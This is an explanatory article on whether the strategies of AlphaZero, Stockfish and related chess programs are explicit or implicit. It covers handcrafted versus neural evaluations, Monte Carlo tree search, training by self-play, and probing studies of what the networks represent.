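# Implicit and explicit strategy in AlphaZero-style game programs

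## What it means for a game program's strategy to be explicit or implicit

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules of each game but no human games to imitate, and it came to play all three better than any person. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, and several strong Go programs learn in much the same way. All of these programs play with recognisable strategies, such as giving up material for an attack. But no programmer wrote those strategies, and the programs output only moves and some numbers, without reasons for the moves.

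An explicit strategy is one that someone has stated in a form a person can read and apply directly, such as a rule, a formula or a list of reasons. "Put your rooks on open files" is an explicit strategy. An implicit strategy is a regularity in a program's play that its internal numbers produce but that is not stated anywhere in the program. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but it is harder to draw once researchers can read some of the internal numbers, or once a player has watched the program long enough to put its habits into words.

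### The parts of a game-playing program

A position is the state of a game at one moment, including where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and whether each side still has the right to castle. Since the early days of computer chess, programs have commonly used two components to choose moves. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes them as a search function, which simulates how human players look ahead in their heads, and an evaluation function, which scores a position numerically. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used both, and people designed the features that its evaluation function counted.

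In AlphaZero a neural network does the evaluating. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The position goes in as a list of numbers, for instance a 1 for every square that holds a white knight and a 0 for every square that does not. The network then transforms the list in stages, called layers. In outline, each layer computes

h(k) = f( W(k) · h(k−1) + b(k) )

where h(k−1) is the list of numbers from the layer before, W(k) and b(k) are the layer's weights, and f is a fixed operation such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers h(k) are the activations of layer k. Weights and activations are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for everything that follows. The weights stay the same from one position to the next once training has ended. The activations are what the network computes from one particular position, and they change whenever a piece moves.

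The last layers output a policy and a value. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, such as 0.41 for a knight move, 0.22 for a pawn push, and small amounts for the rest. The value predicts the result from this position, either as one number (say, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win) or as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

The network can choose a move alone, by taking the one with the highest probability. The full program also uses tree search, which examines possible continuations move by move. Older chess programs tried to cover every move, because one that looks harmless may lead to an attack several moves later. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat explains samples continuations and deliberately leaves many out. The network's policy steers the sampling towards promising moves, and its value output scores the positions where the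 search stops. The full program's move therefore depends on both the network's initial output and the search, which can add to or overturn it.

AlphaZero trains by self-play, meaning it plays games against itself, and a procedure gradually adjusts its weights based on those games. What the program has learned about chess is stored in the weights as millions of numbers. None of them is labelled "king safety", and they include no written advice about developing the knights early.

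### A queen that comes out too early

Philosophers discussed a version of this puzzle long before neural networks played good chess. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay in the 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett reported a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This description helped predict the program's play, since opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board. Although the program represented many other things explicitly, it contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early".

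In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) asked what could make such a description true, and found that several quite different machines would fit it.

A chess program can follow a general instruction to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game that piece is usually the queen, so the running program constructs the goal of deploying the queen. This goal is present in the program's memory during a game but not in its source code.

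Another program might bring its queen out early because of the order in which it considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the least valuable piece and moves on to the next only when it finds no acceptable move. Suppose also that the programmer designed its scoring for the middle game, so it rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program keeps rejecting moves by the minor pieces and turns to the queen on move five. It does this even though the order looks like a precaution against early queen moves, and it never represents early queen deployment as a goal.

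The habit can also depend on the opponents. Cummins imagines a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. He compares this to driving directions. "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" will get a visitor to a particular house without giving its address, but the same directions would lead somewhere else in another town.

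Finally, the program might contain the plain instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy its queen early. It executes the rule as a rubber band executes "if pulled, then stretch". The program represents the position and can reason from that representation, but it cannot use the rule as a premise or weigh evidence for or against it.

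A spectator who saw only the games might be unable to tell these machines apart, but they would respond differently to changes. Rewriting the aggression score would end the behavior in one of them, and a run of weak opponents would end it in another. So a description of how a program plays can be accurate and predictive without identifying what inside the program makes it play that way.

In Cummins's last case, the line of source code about the queen is explicit to people who read the code, whatever one thinks about the program's beliefs. The program therefore has an explicit strategy by the definition above. Cummins adds that the programmer, at least, believed the queen should come out early. AlphaZero's strategy can't be traced to a programmer's belief in this way, because DeepMind's programmers wrote the training procedure and the search but did not put any particular view about queens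 into the weights.

### How much work it takes to get the information out

A game program may contain a strategy that can be extracted even if nobody wrote it down. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), treats computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 determines the number 5, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to find it, which the numeral "5" doesn't require. Kirsh later described explicitness as a matter of degree that depends on how much computation it takes to recover or use the information.

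This helps with an old problem about implicit knowledge, which is that too much of it seems to exist. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so perfect play would seem to be implicit in the rulebook. A large enough computation could in principle derive it, but no one could carry that computation out. Kirsh allows that when recovering knowledge takes too much computation, a system might not represent that knowledge at all, even implicitly.

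The effort needed to extract information also depends on who is extracting it. Someone who has memorised the cubes sees immediately that ∛125 is 5. Similarly, AlphaZero easily uses the information in its weights, with one pass through the network for each position, while a person with a printout of the weights would find that information very hard to extract.

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects to defining explicitness by ease of access alone. On that definition, everything stored in a network's weights that the network can readily use would be explicit, even when the network is not using it. Steiner distinguishes what a system could access now from what it is accessing, and proposes that a system represents something explicitly at a given time only if a distinct structure that has the function of carrying that content occurs in it at that time. The structure may be spread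 over many units and share units with other structures, but it must not coincide entirely with another one. Weights usually fail this test because the same weights store many contents at once, though they can still affect what the system does.

Steiner's and Kirsh's views can be combined when describing a chess network. A pattern of activations that occurs when, and only when, the white king is in danger is a fair candidate for an explicit representation in Steiner's sense. The general know-how that turns danger into a defensive move is stored in the weights and is not explicit in that sense. Kirsh's measure, which is how much a given reader must do to recover something, applies to both.

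It also makes sense of something odd about layers. Each layer computes its numbers only from those of the layer before, so no layer can contain information about the position that the input lacked. In the notation of information theory, if X is the position, C is some fact about it, and H(k) is the list of activations at layer k, then

I(C; H(k)) ≤ I(C; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this measure the network's later layers can at best break even, and often they lose something. What can they be for?

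The same information can be easy or hard to read, depending on how it is represented. If the pixels of a cat photograph are shuffled according to a fixed list, a viewer no longer sees a cat, but no information is lost, because anyone with the list can restore the picture. Encryption makes the original impossible to recover in practice without the key. A trained network does the reverse and makes information easier to read. The piece locations given to a chess network determine whether the white king is in check, but finding out from them requires tracing lines along ranks, files and diagonals and looking for knights. After several layers, a single activation might be large when the king is in check and zero otherwise. This activation adds no information to the input, but it lets a reader tell whether the king is in check with almost no work.

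McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured this effect in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They used probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations, and could predict many human chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's inner layers than from its input. They kept the probes simple because a powerful enough probe could work out from the raw position whether the king is in check, and its success would then be little evidence about AlphaZero.

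### Four questions that run together

Someone who asks whether a program's strategy is explicit may have any of these in mind:

- Is there a written statement of it in the program?
- Can researchers decode it from the activations?
- Does it cause the program's moves?
- Can a person state it and apply it to new positions?

When a short program has one readable rule that it always follows, these questions all have the same answer, so people rarely notice that they have asked more than one. In other programs the answers can differ. A program may contain a readable rule in a branch of the code that never runs. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation between a concept and the activations, and do not establish causation. A person may also fail to grasp a rule that is written down, and if a player can recite a rule but not use it, the rule is explicit only in its wording.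 The pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2023), in a post on explicitness for the AI Alignment Forum, describes being able to define every term in an expression without really knowing what the expression means.

A hypothetical chess program, trained by self-play, trades queens nine times out of ten when it is a pawn ahead and a trade is possible. When material is level, it trades them about half the time. A commentator sums this up as "when ahead, trade queens", which is also standard advice in chess books.

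The weights file contains no sentence stating the commentator's rule that the side that is ahead should trade queens. Researchers can, however, determine almost without error which side is ahead by applying a simple formula to the activations of a middle layer. This gives them the rule's condition, but to find the rule itself they would also have to find a link between being ahead and trading queens.

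They look for it by intervening. When they alter the activations so that the formula outputs "level" and everything else stays the same, the program still trades queens as often as before. When they instead alter a pattern that tracks danger to the program's own king, the extra trades stop. In the training games, the side with the extra pawn had often won it by sending pieces far from its king, so being ahead and having an exposed king tended to occur together. The program was trading queens to remove the opponent's queen as an attacker.

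The rule "when ahead, trade queens" does not cause the program's moves, but a club player can learn it in a minute, apply it in new positions, and probably win more games by doing so. Researchers can decode the pattern that does cause the program's moves, and changing it changes them. But the pattern is a weighted sum of several hundred activations, which nobody could calculate during a game, and it matches only roughly what a player would call an exposed king.

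It would be wrong to say that the program in this example works by following textbook advice. Its strategy could be described as decoded, but a chess player would have no way to use the result.

Transparent reasoning sets a higher standard, because an account of why a program chose a move must be readable and also match the computation that chose it. McGrath and colleagues make a similar distinction between explanations that reflect a model's computational processes and "some alternative rationalisation". The commentator's rule is readable but doesn't match the program's computation, while the weighted sum matches it, at least for the trades, but is barely readable.

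A single account would need both properties to meet the standard, and one can test whether it matches how the program chooses its moves. If the exposed king is the stated reason for the trade, then making the king safe while changing as little else as possible should make the trade less likely, and adding or removing a spare pawn should matter much less. The account would also have to cover the search. If the program rejected the network's preferred move because its search found a reply six moves deep, even a perfect explanation of the network's preference would not explain the move the program played.

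Chess programs already print something that resembles an explicit account of their strategy. This is the principal variation, the sequence of moves that the search found best for both sides. A reader can play through it to see the predicted continuation. But it ends in a position to which the network has given a value of, say, +0.3, with no reason for that value.

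## Stockfish: from a written evaluation formula to a trained network

Until 2020, Stockfish, a free, open-source chess program developed by volunteers, scored positions with a written formula. A reader could break down the score at the end of a principal variation into named parts such as mobility and king safety. Stockfish now uses a neural network instead and plays much better. The program contained both for three years, so researchers could compare them on the same positions. The first networks were also trained on the formula's scores, so researchers can ask whether self-play or storage in a network makes a program's strategy unreadable.

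### A score made of named terms

A handcrafted evaluation is a position-scoring formula whose features people chose. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe Stockfish's as a weighted sum:

v(s) = φ(s)ᵀw = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + … + φₙ(s)wₙ

Here s is the position, φᵢ(s) measures how much of feature i it contains, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. The features include the point values of the pieces, bonuses and penalties for the squares they stand on, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops.

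*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists thirteen terms in a later version of the formula. The formula adds points for rooks on open files and for knights and bishops on good central squares, and subtracts points for isolated or doubled pawns. The king safety score depends on weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking chances. A term called "winnable" scales the score down in endings known to be hard to win, such as those with bishops on opposite colours. Stockfish computed each feature separately for the middlegame and the endgame, then blended the two values according to how much material was left.

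Chess programmers count in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In an invented position, White is a pawn up, but White's pieces have four fewer safe squares to move to than Black's, and White's king has weaker shelter:

| Term | Reason | Centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| Material | One extra pawn | +100 |
| Mobility | Four fewer squares, at 5 each | −20 |
| King shelter | Weaker pawn cover | −40 |
| Total | | +40 |

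White is slightly better, for the reasons listed in the table. The real formula had many more terms, but a reader could break down its scores in the same way.

### From a score to a move

Stockfish chooses a move by combining these scores with a minimax search. It works backwards from the positions where the search stops, assuming that White will pick the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest.

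Alpha-beta search gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose Stockfish, playing White, has found that its first candidate move guarantees at least +40. It then finds a Black reply to the second candidate that leads to −150. Black can now hold White to −150 or worse, so the program rejects the second candidate without examining Black's other replies.

The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken a defended knight, the material count shows White a knight ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Stockfish therefore runs a quiescence search, which follows captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, before applying the formula.

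Minimax passes a single final score back up the tree unchanged, so when Stockfish displayed +40, a reader could play through the principal variation to its last position and split the +40 into terms. A reader could also predict the effect of changing a weight. In the example, raising the penalty for weak shelter from 40 to 90 changes the total from +40 to −10, which favors Black. The evaluation therefore meets the standard for transparent reasoning, because the readable account of a score is also the computation that produced it.

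The formula includes no reasons for its weights. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish's developers set them by a combination of manual and automatic tuning. The developers test changes on Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between versions of the program. They might keep a mobility weight of 5 because it wins more games than 4 or 6, without needing to know why. That weight may not measure what mobility is worth on its own, because the formula has a separate term for space, which also estimates how easily a side can manoeuvre. The best weight for one term probably depends on how much the other already covers.

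The search is also hard to follow. Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero in 2017, examined about 70 million positions a second, or roughly four billion in a one-minute move. The principal variation is only one line from the search tree, and the reasons for rejecting every other move are spread over the rest.

Stockfish's team explains in its FAQ that the program discards unpromising branches of the search tree, searches others less deeply and extends important ones, such as checks. At depth 50, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. So even when Stockfish had an explicit evaluation, a reader could fully explain its scores for single positions but only partly explain its moves.

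### The change to a network

The developers added a network to Stockfish on 6 August 2020, as they announced in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs in 2018. Its input is essentially a list of which pieces stand on which squares. The first layer adds up one column of weights for each piece on the board, so when a knight moves from g1 to f3 the program can correct the old sum:

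h(new) = h(old) − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

The columns for the other pieces do not change, although a king move requires more recalculation. The reduced computation matters because alpha-beta search needs an enormous number of evaluations. Even so, Stockfish typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as with the formula, according to its documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, which also covers evaluation.

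The better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. In 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored about 63% of the available points, a gain of 93 Elo rating points. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 Elo points.

Stockfish still used the formula for some positions at first. On the day of the merge, MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material and kept the faster formula for the rest. The next release, Stockfish 12, used the network by default. Stockfish's developers reported that, against version 11, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost.

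In July 2023 the developers deleted the formula. According to their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it was no longer important for playing strength but still made up about a quarter of the code. They had hoped to find ideas for new network inputs in it, but had not. By then Stockfish used the formula only where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points. According to the documentation, the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the formula, and the developers added a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions quickly.

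Some players missed the written formula, even though it no longer helped Stockfish win. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a user named amchess argued that the network was too strong for people to learn from directly, but that a player could find interesting patterns by comparing its scores with the formula's named terms. amchess reported that many grandmasters found this useful.

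The change also affected the meaning of the score. Under the formula, +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. VandeVondele (2022) explains in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* that the network's output no longer had a fixed relation to the value of a pawn and drifted from release to release. Stockfish had a 50% chance of winning a test game against itself at a score of 113 centipawns in June 2020, but at 167 in July 2022. The developers therefore rescaled the output so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The score's meaning now comes from game statistics, and a reader can no longer recover it by adding up the terms of a formula.

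Human-chosen features have since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs" so that the evaluation could take account of threatened pieces more naturally. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed redundant threat features, added features that describe pairs of pawns, and dropped the small second network. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. People decide what these inputs describe, as they did for the formula, but training determines how the network combines them.

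### What the network kept from the formula

Pálsson and Björnsson compared the written formula and the network in Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both. They drew 100,000 random positions from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated. For each position, they computed the formula's thirteen terms, its score and the network's score, all without search.

The first attempt to reconstruct the network's scores used a weighted sum of the thirteen terms. The two evaluations were close on basic material. Both gave the pieces roughly the values found in chess books, though the network's values were slightly lower relative to pawns. But overall, the best weighted sum explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores.

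To see which terms mattered most, the researchers calculated Shapley values. A term's Shapley value is the average improvement in the fit when that term joins a set of others, taken over all the possible combinations. These were the largest:

| Term | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
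| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

King safety was the third most important term in the formula but only the sixth for the network, where its value was less than a quarter as large.

The size of the overall gap is less certain than the researchers' text suggests. Shapley values computed this way should add up to the share of variation that all the terms explain together. The formula's thirteen values add up to 1.00, but the network's add up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the researchers' figure of "less than 50%". On either figure, the named terms leave at least a quarter of the variation in the network's evaluations unexplained.

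Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network had found a more effective way of assessing king safety, despite the low value for king safety. They looked at positions where the formula and the network disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network judged the attack more realistically. The network was also better at evaluating forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The conclusion is plausible, but they chose these positions for the disagreement and inspected them by hand, so the examples don't establish how often the network is right. The study also didn't produce a new rule for king safety that a player could use.

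They also trained probes to predict Stockfish's terms from the network's input and from its first hidden layer, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. All the terms were easier to predict from the first layer than from the input. Accuracy for "winnable" rose more than fourfold, while accuracy for "space", one of the least important terms, hardly improved. This looks like evidence that the network builds up the terms it needs. However, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) later found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe can predict a concept and how important that concept is to the output.

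In a single evaluation, the network could detect some threats that the old version of Stockfish needed a search to find. McGrath and colleagues had found similar abilities in AlphaZero and attributed them to the program learning a policy alongside a value. Stockfish's network has no policy output, so the ability cannot depend on one. It more likely comes from training on scores produced by searches, through which the network learned to estimate in one step what a search would discover over several moves.

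### Where the opacity comes from

The first NNUE networks learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. In the first round of training, those evaluations came from the handcrafted formula. In outline, the procedure adjusted the weights to reduce

( N(s) − V(s) )²

where N(s) is the network's score for a position and V(s) is the score that Stockfish's search had returned. Trainers could also mix in the results of games. A developer of another engine, Arasan, explains in the forum thread *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (2022) that a setting called lambda controls the mixture, and believes that recent versions of Stockfish trained on evaluations alone.

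A person could have split each of those first scores into named terms, but the training data contained only the totals. For the invented position above, the network would have received the board and the total of +40, but not the +100 for the pawn, the −20 for mobility or the −40 for shelter. Many other combinations also add up to +40, and training rewarded the network for matching the total regardless of how it calculated it.

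So a network can be hard to interpret even when it was trained on scores from a written formula. The test is imperfect, because the training positions came from games that Stockfish played against itself, and some people ran a second round of training on scores from the first network. But the first-round scores came from features that people had chosen, whereas AlphaZero was trained without such scores.

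Later versions are less useful for this comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) confirmed that Stockfish's newest network at the time had been trained on data from Leela, a program that learns by self-play. Stockfish's developers trained version 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions. Pálsson and Björnsson's measurements on version 14.1 therefore cannot show which of the network's knowledge came from Stockfish and which came from Leela.

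Some older programs trained by self-play but stored the result in a formula. Silver and colleagues describe one called Meep, whose evaluation was a weighted sum of handcrafted features. Meep started with random weights, learned by self-play, and then beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. Its weights, like those in Stockfish's formula, came without reasons, but a person could still see which feature each one applied to.

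Self-play is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. The way a program stores its evaluation matters more. In a weighted sum, an extra safe square adds the same 5 centipawns whatever else is on the board. In Stockfish's network, each unit in a hidden layer has a minimum and a maximum output, so the same change to the input can have a large effect in one position and none in another, where the unit is already at its limit. A reader can't attach a fixed meaning to a weight, because its effect depends on the other pieces.

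A formula can also become unreadable just because it is too large. Silver and colleagues mention a shogi program whose evaluation had a million features, with weights learned from expert human moves. A player could trace any of its scores to individual features but could not learn all of them.

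## AlphaZero: how self-play stores strategy in network weights

AlphaZero learns by self-play and stores what it learns in a network, combining two things that were separate in Stockfish's history. DeepMind introduced it in December 2017 as a general version of AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go in nearly the same way. People wrote its search and training procedure, and both are simple enough to work through by hand.

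### From the board to two outputs

Silver and colleagues encoded a chess position as 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each kind of piece on each side, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, making 112. The last seven planes give the side to move, the move number, the four castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move rule. The resulting 7,616 numbers describe the board and the information needed to apply the rules, and none measures mobility or king safety.

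The network processes these numbers mainly by convolution. A convolution computes new numbers for each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. McGrath and colleagues describe a version with 20 residual blocks, each containing two convolutions. In outline, a block computes

h(k) = f( h(k−1) + g(h(k−1)) )

where g stands for the two convolutions and f replaces negative numbers with zero. A block therefore adds a correction to the previous activations and does not start afresh. Each block ends with 256 numbers for every square, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations.

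The depth lets information cross the board, since each convolution carries it only one square further. A bishop on a1 cannot affect the numbers for h8 until the seventh convolution, in the fourth block. The depth also makes the network large. A single convolution has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, and the blocks together have more than 20 million.

Two small groups of layers, known as heads, turn the last block's activations into the outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves (73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The value head produces one number between −1 and 1, the expected result for the side to move.

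### How the search chooses what to examine

For each legal move in each position it has reached, the search stores a visit count N, a prior P and an average value Q. N is the number of times the search has tried the move. P is the probability that the network's policy gave the move.

The search runs a series of simulations. Each one starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network then produces a policy, which supplies the priors for the next moves, and a value for the position. The search passes this value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average value. The value changes sign at each step because what is good for White is bad for Black.

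Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that picks each move along the way. The simulation takes the move with the highest score on

Q + c·P·√N_total / (1 + N)

where N_total is the number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. According to *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), this is still the most common selection rule in programs of this kind. The constant varies between them. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) it starts at 2.5 and rises so slowly that it is still only about 2.54 after 800 visits.

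Suppose that c is 1.5 and that a position has three legal moves, which the search has visited 64 times in total. The square root of 64 is 8, so the scores are:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 50 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 8 / 51 = 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 8 / 11 = 0.33 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | −0.20 | 1.5 × 0.10 × 8 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.04 |

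The next simulation explores B, which has the best average and only ten visits. Move C has a larger bonus than A, but its results have been too poor for the bonus to make up for them.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits when the search ends, which need not be the move with the best average. If the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play A. If the search continued and B's average stayed at 0.25, the formula would select B for each of the next 78 simulations, and B would overtake A's visit count after 41 of them. The same network and formula can therefore lead to A or B, depending on how long the search runs.

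Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, list this delay among the weaknesses of the method. They also proved that the visit shares approximate the solution to a tidy mathematical problem, which is to choose the probabilities y that maximise

q·y − λ·KL(π_θ, y)

Here q is the list of average values, π_θ is the network's policy, and KL measures how far y departs from that policy. The factor λ shrinks as the number of visits grows. The search favours moves with good averages but stays close to the network's policy, though less closely the longer it runs. This is an explicit account of the search procedure, and a person can apply it. But it contains no knowledge of chess, so it would be equally true of a program that played the opening badly.

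Stockfish's minimax search passes a single final score up the tree, while AlphaZero's Q is the mean of the network's values for all the positions examined below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top.

### What training keeps

During self-play, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and then picked a move at random, in proportion to the visit counts. It also mixed random noise into the network's priors for the current position, so that it sometimes tried moves to which the network gave a low probability. At the end of a game, it scored the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then stored each position as training data, along with the visit shares π and z from the point of view of the side to move.

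If the search in the example had stopped at 64 visits, the visit shares would be 50/64, 10/64 and 4/64, or about 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. Training would keep these three numbers and the game result z, but not the averages of 0.10, 0.25 and −0.20 or the continuations that produced them. z also doesn't show which move decided the game. If the side to move stood well here but lost because of a blunder thirty moves later, the position would still get −1.

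The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted value v. The second is smallest when the network's policy p equals the visit shares. The third adds up the squares of all the weights θ and discourages large ones. Its constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is unrelated to the c in the search rule.

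Suppose that the network had predicted v = 0.20, that its policy was the list of priors in the table, and that the side to move went on to win. Then the first two parts are

(1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

−(0.78 ln 0.60 + 0.16 ln 0.30 + 0.06 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.73

The second figure could fall to about 0.66 if the policy matched the visit shares exactly. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Here it would push the value up towards 1 and the policy towards 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. It would make B less likely, even though the search had just found B to be the most promising move. After a longer search, the update would have made B more likely, but the network is trained only on the visit shares it receives.

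Silver and colleagues repeated such adjustments 700,000 times for chess, using 4,096 positions each time, while the program played 44 million games. The training took nine hours, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. Each adjustment is a compromise between thousands of positions, so no weight records what the program learned from any particular game.

The procedure works because the search usually improves on the network's policy. The network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better policy, and the cycle repeats. Results from Go show that the weights alone hold a strong strategy, though the full program is far stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero study, Silver and colleagues had the trained network play its most probable move without any search. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European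 champion Fan Hui in 2015. With its own search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

### The results of 2017

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute a move. It won 28 (25 as White), drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues argue that it succeeded with so few positions because its network directs the search to the most promising lines.

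Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the match conditions because Stockfish had too little memory for its hash tables, the version was a year old, and the fixed time per move prevented it from spending longer on critical positions. DeepMind later ran a match of 1,000 games under conditions closer to those of a computer championship, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Both results are now out of date because the versions of Stockfish that use a neural network are much stronger.

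The openings AlphaZero learned from self-play are more directly relevant to implicit strategy. Silver and colleagues examined the twelve openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero discovered all twelve by itself and played each frequently during training. Chess books justify these openings with advice about controlling the centre and developing pieces quickly. AlphaZero found the same moves without this advice, and it outputs them as probabilities. The agreement is good evidence that the openings are sound, but it doesn't show whether the network rates them highly for the reasons in the books.

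### Why this training yields no stated reasons

The argument has four premises:

1. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss depends only on how well the network's outputs match the visit shares and the results.
2. Networks that match them equally well can differ in how readable they are inside.
3. The search tree, which contains the continuations behind the visit shares, is not part of the training data.
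4. The network outputs only move probabilities and a predicted result.

Training therefore does not teach the network to output reasons for its moves, and it does not favour weights from which a person could read those reasons.

The design of the system settles all of this except the claim about readability, which a small example can support. Let m be a side's material advantage and k its advantage in king safety, and suppose that the correct score is m + 2k. Two tiny networks, without the step f, both compute it:

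Network 1: u₁ = m, u₂ = k, output = u₁ + 2u₂

Network 2: u₁ = m + k, u₂ = m − k, output = 1.5u₁ − 0.5u₂

With m = 1 and k = −0.4, both networks output 0.2, and their outputs match on every other position too. Each unit in the first network has an obvious name, but both units in the second mix material with king safety, and neither corresponds to a concept found in chess books. The part of the loss that measures accuracy is the same for both networks. The penalty on large weights is lower for the second, which is harder to interpret, because its squared weights add up to 6.5 rather than 7.

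*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in networks that draw a picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display what every hidden unit computes as an image. One network drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved pictures without a fixed target. The researchers trained another network to draw the same skull using gradient descent. The evolved network kept different features of the picture largely separate. The trained network split single regularities into disconnected pieces and tangled them with others, which the researchers compare to badly organised software full of copied code. When they varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at changing one meaningful feature of the picture at a time.

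These networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues present their wider claim about large networks as a hypothesis. But the comparison supports the premise, which requires only that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly internally. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also argues that orderly solutions are rare among those that solve a given problem. If so, a procedure that accepts any accurate solution will probably find a disorderly one. This is weaker evidence about AlphaZero, because gradient descent does not sample solutions at random, and some tasks may lead it to orderly ones.

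A developer could add a third output that names a reason for each move. But training it would require examples of correct reasons, which self-play doesn't produce. They would have to come from human commentary or from a formula like Stockfish's old evaluation formula. Even then, the network could learn to name the reason a commentator would give while choosing its moves in some other way.

The inside of the network could still be readable under this argument. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes readability, and a concept that helps predict search visits and game results may well appear in the activations. Even in the second toy network, a reader can recover the material advantage exactly by averaging the two units. McGrath and colleagues' probes used the same principle to predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations.

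The network may still do some planning of its own. It is trained to match the visit shares from a search that looks ahead, and working out some continuations within its 20 blocks would help it do so. Training may therefore encourage this kind of planning, and researchers have found signs of it in Leela Chess Zero's network.

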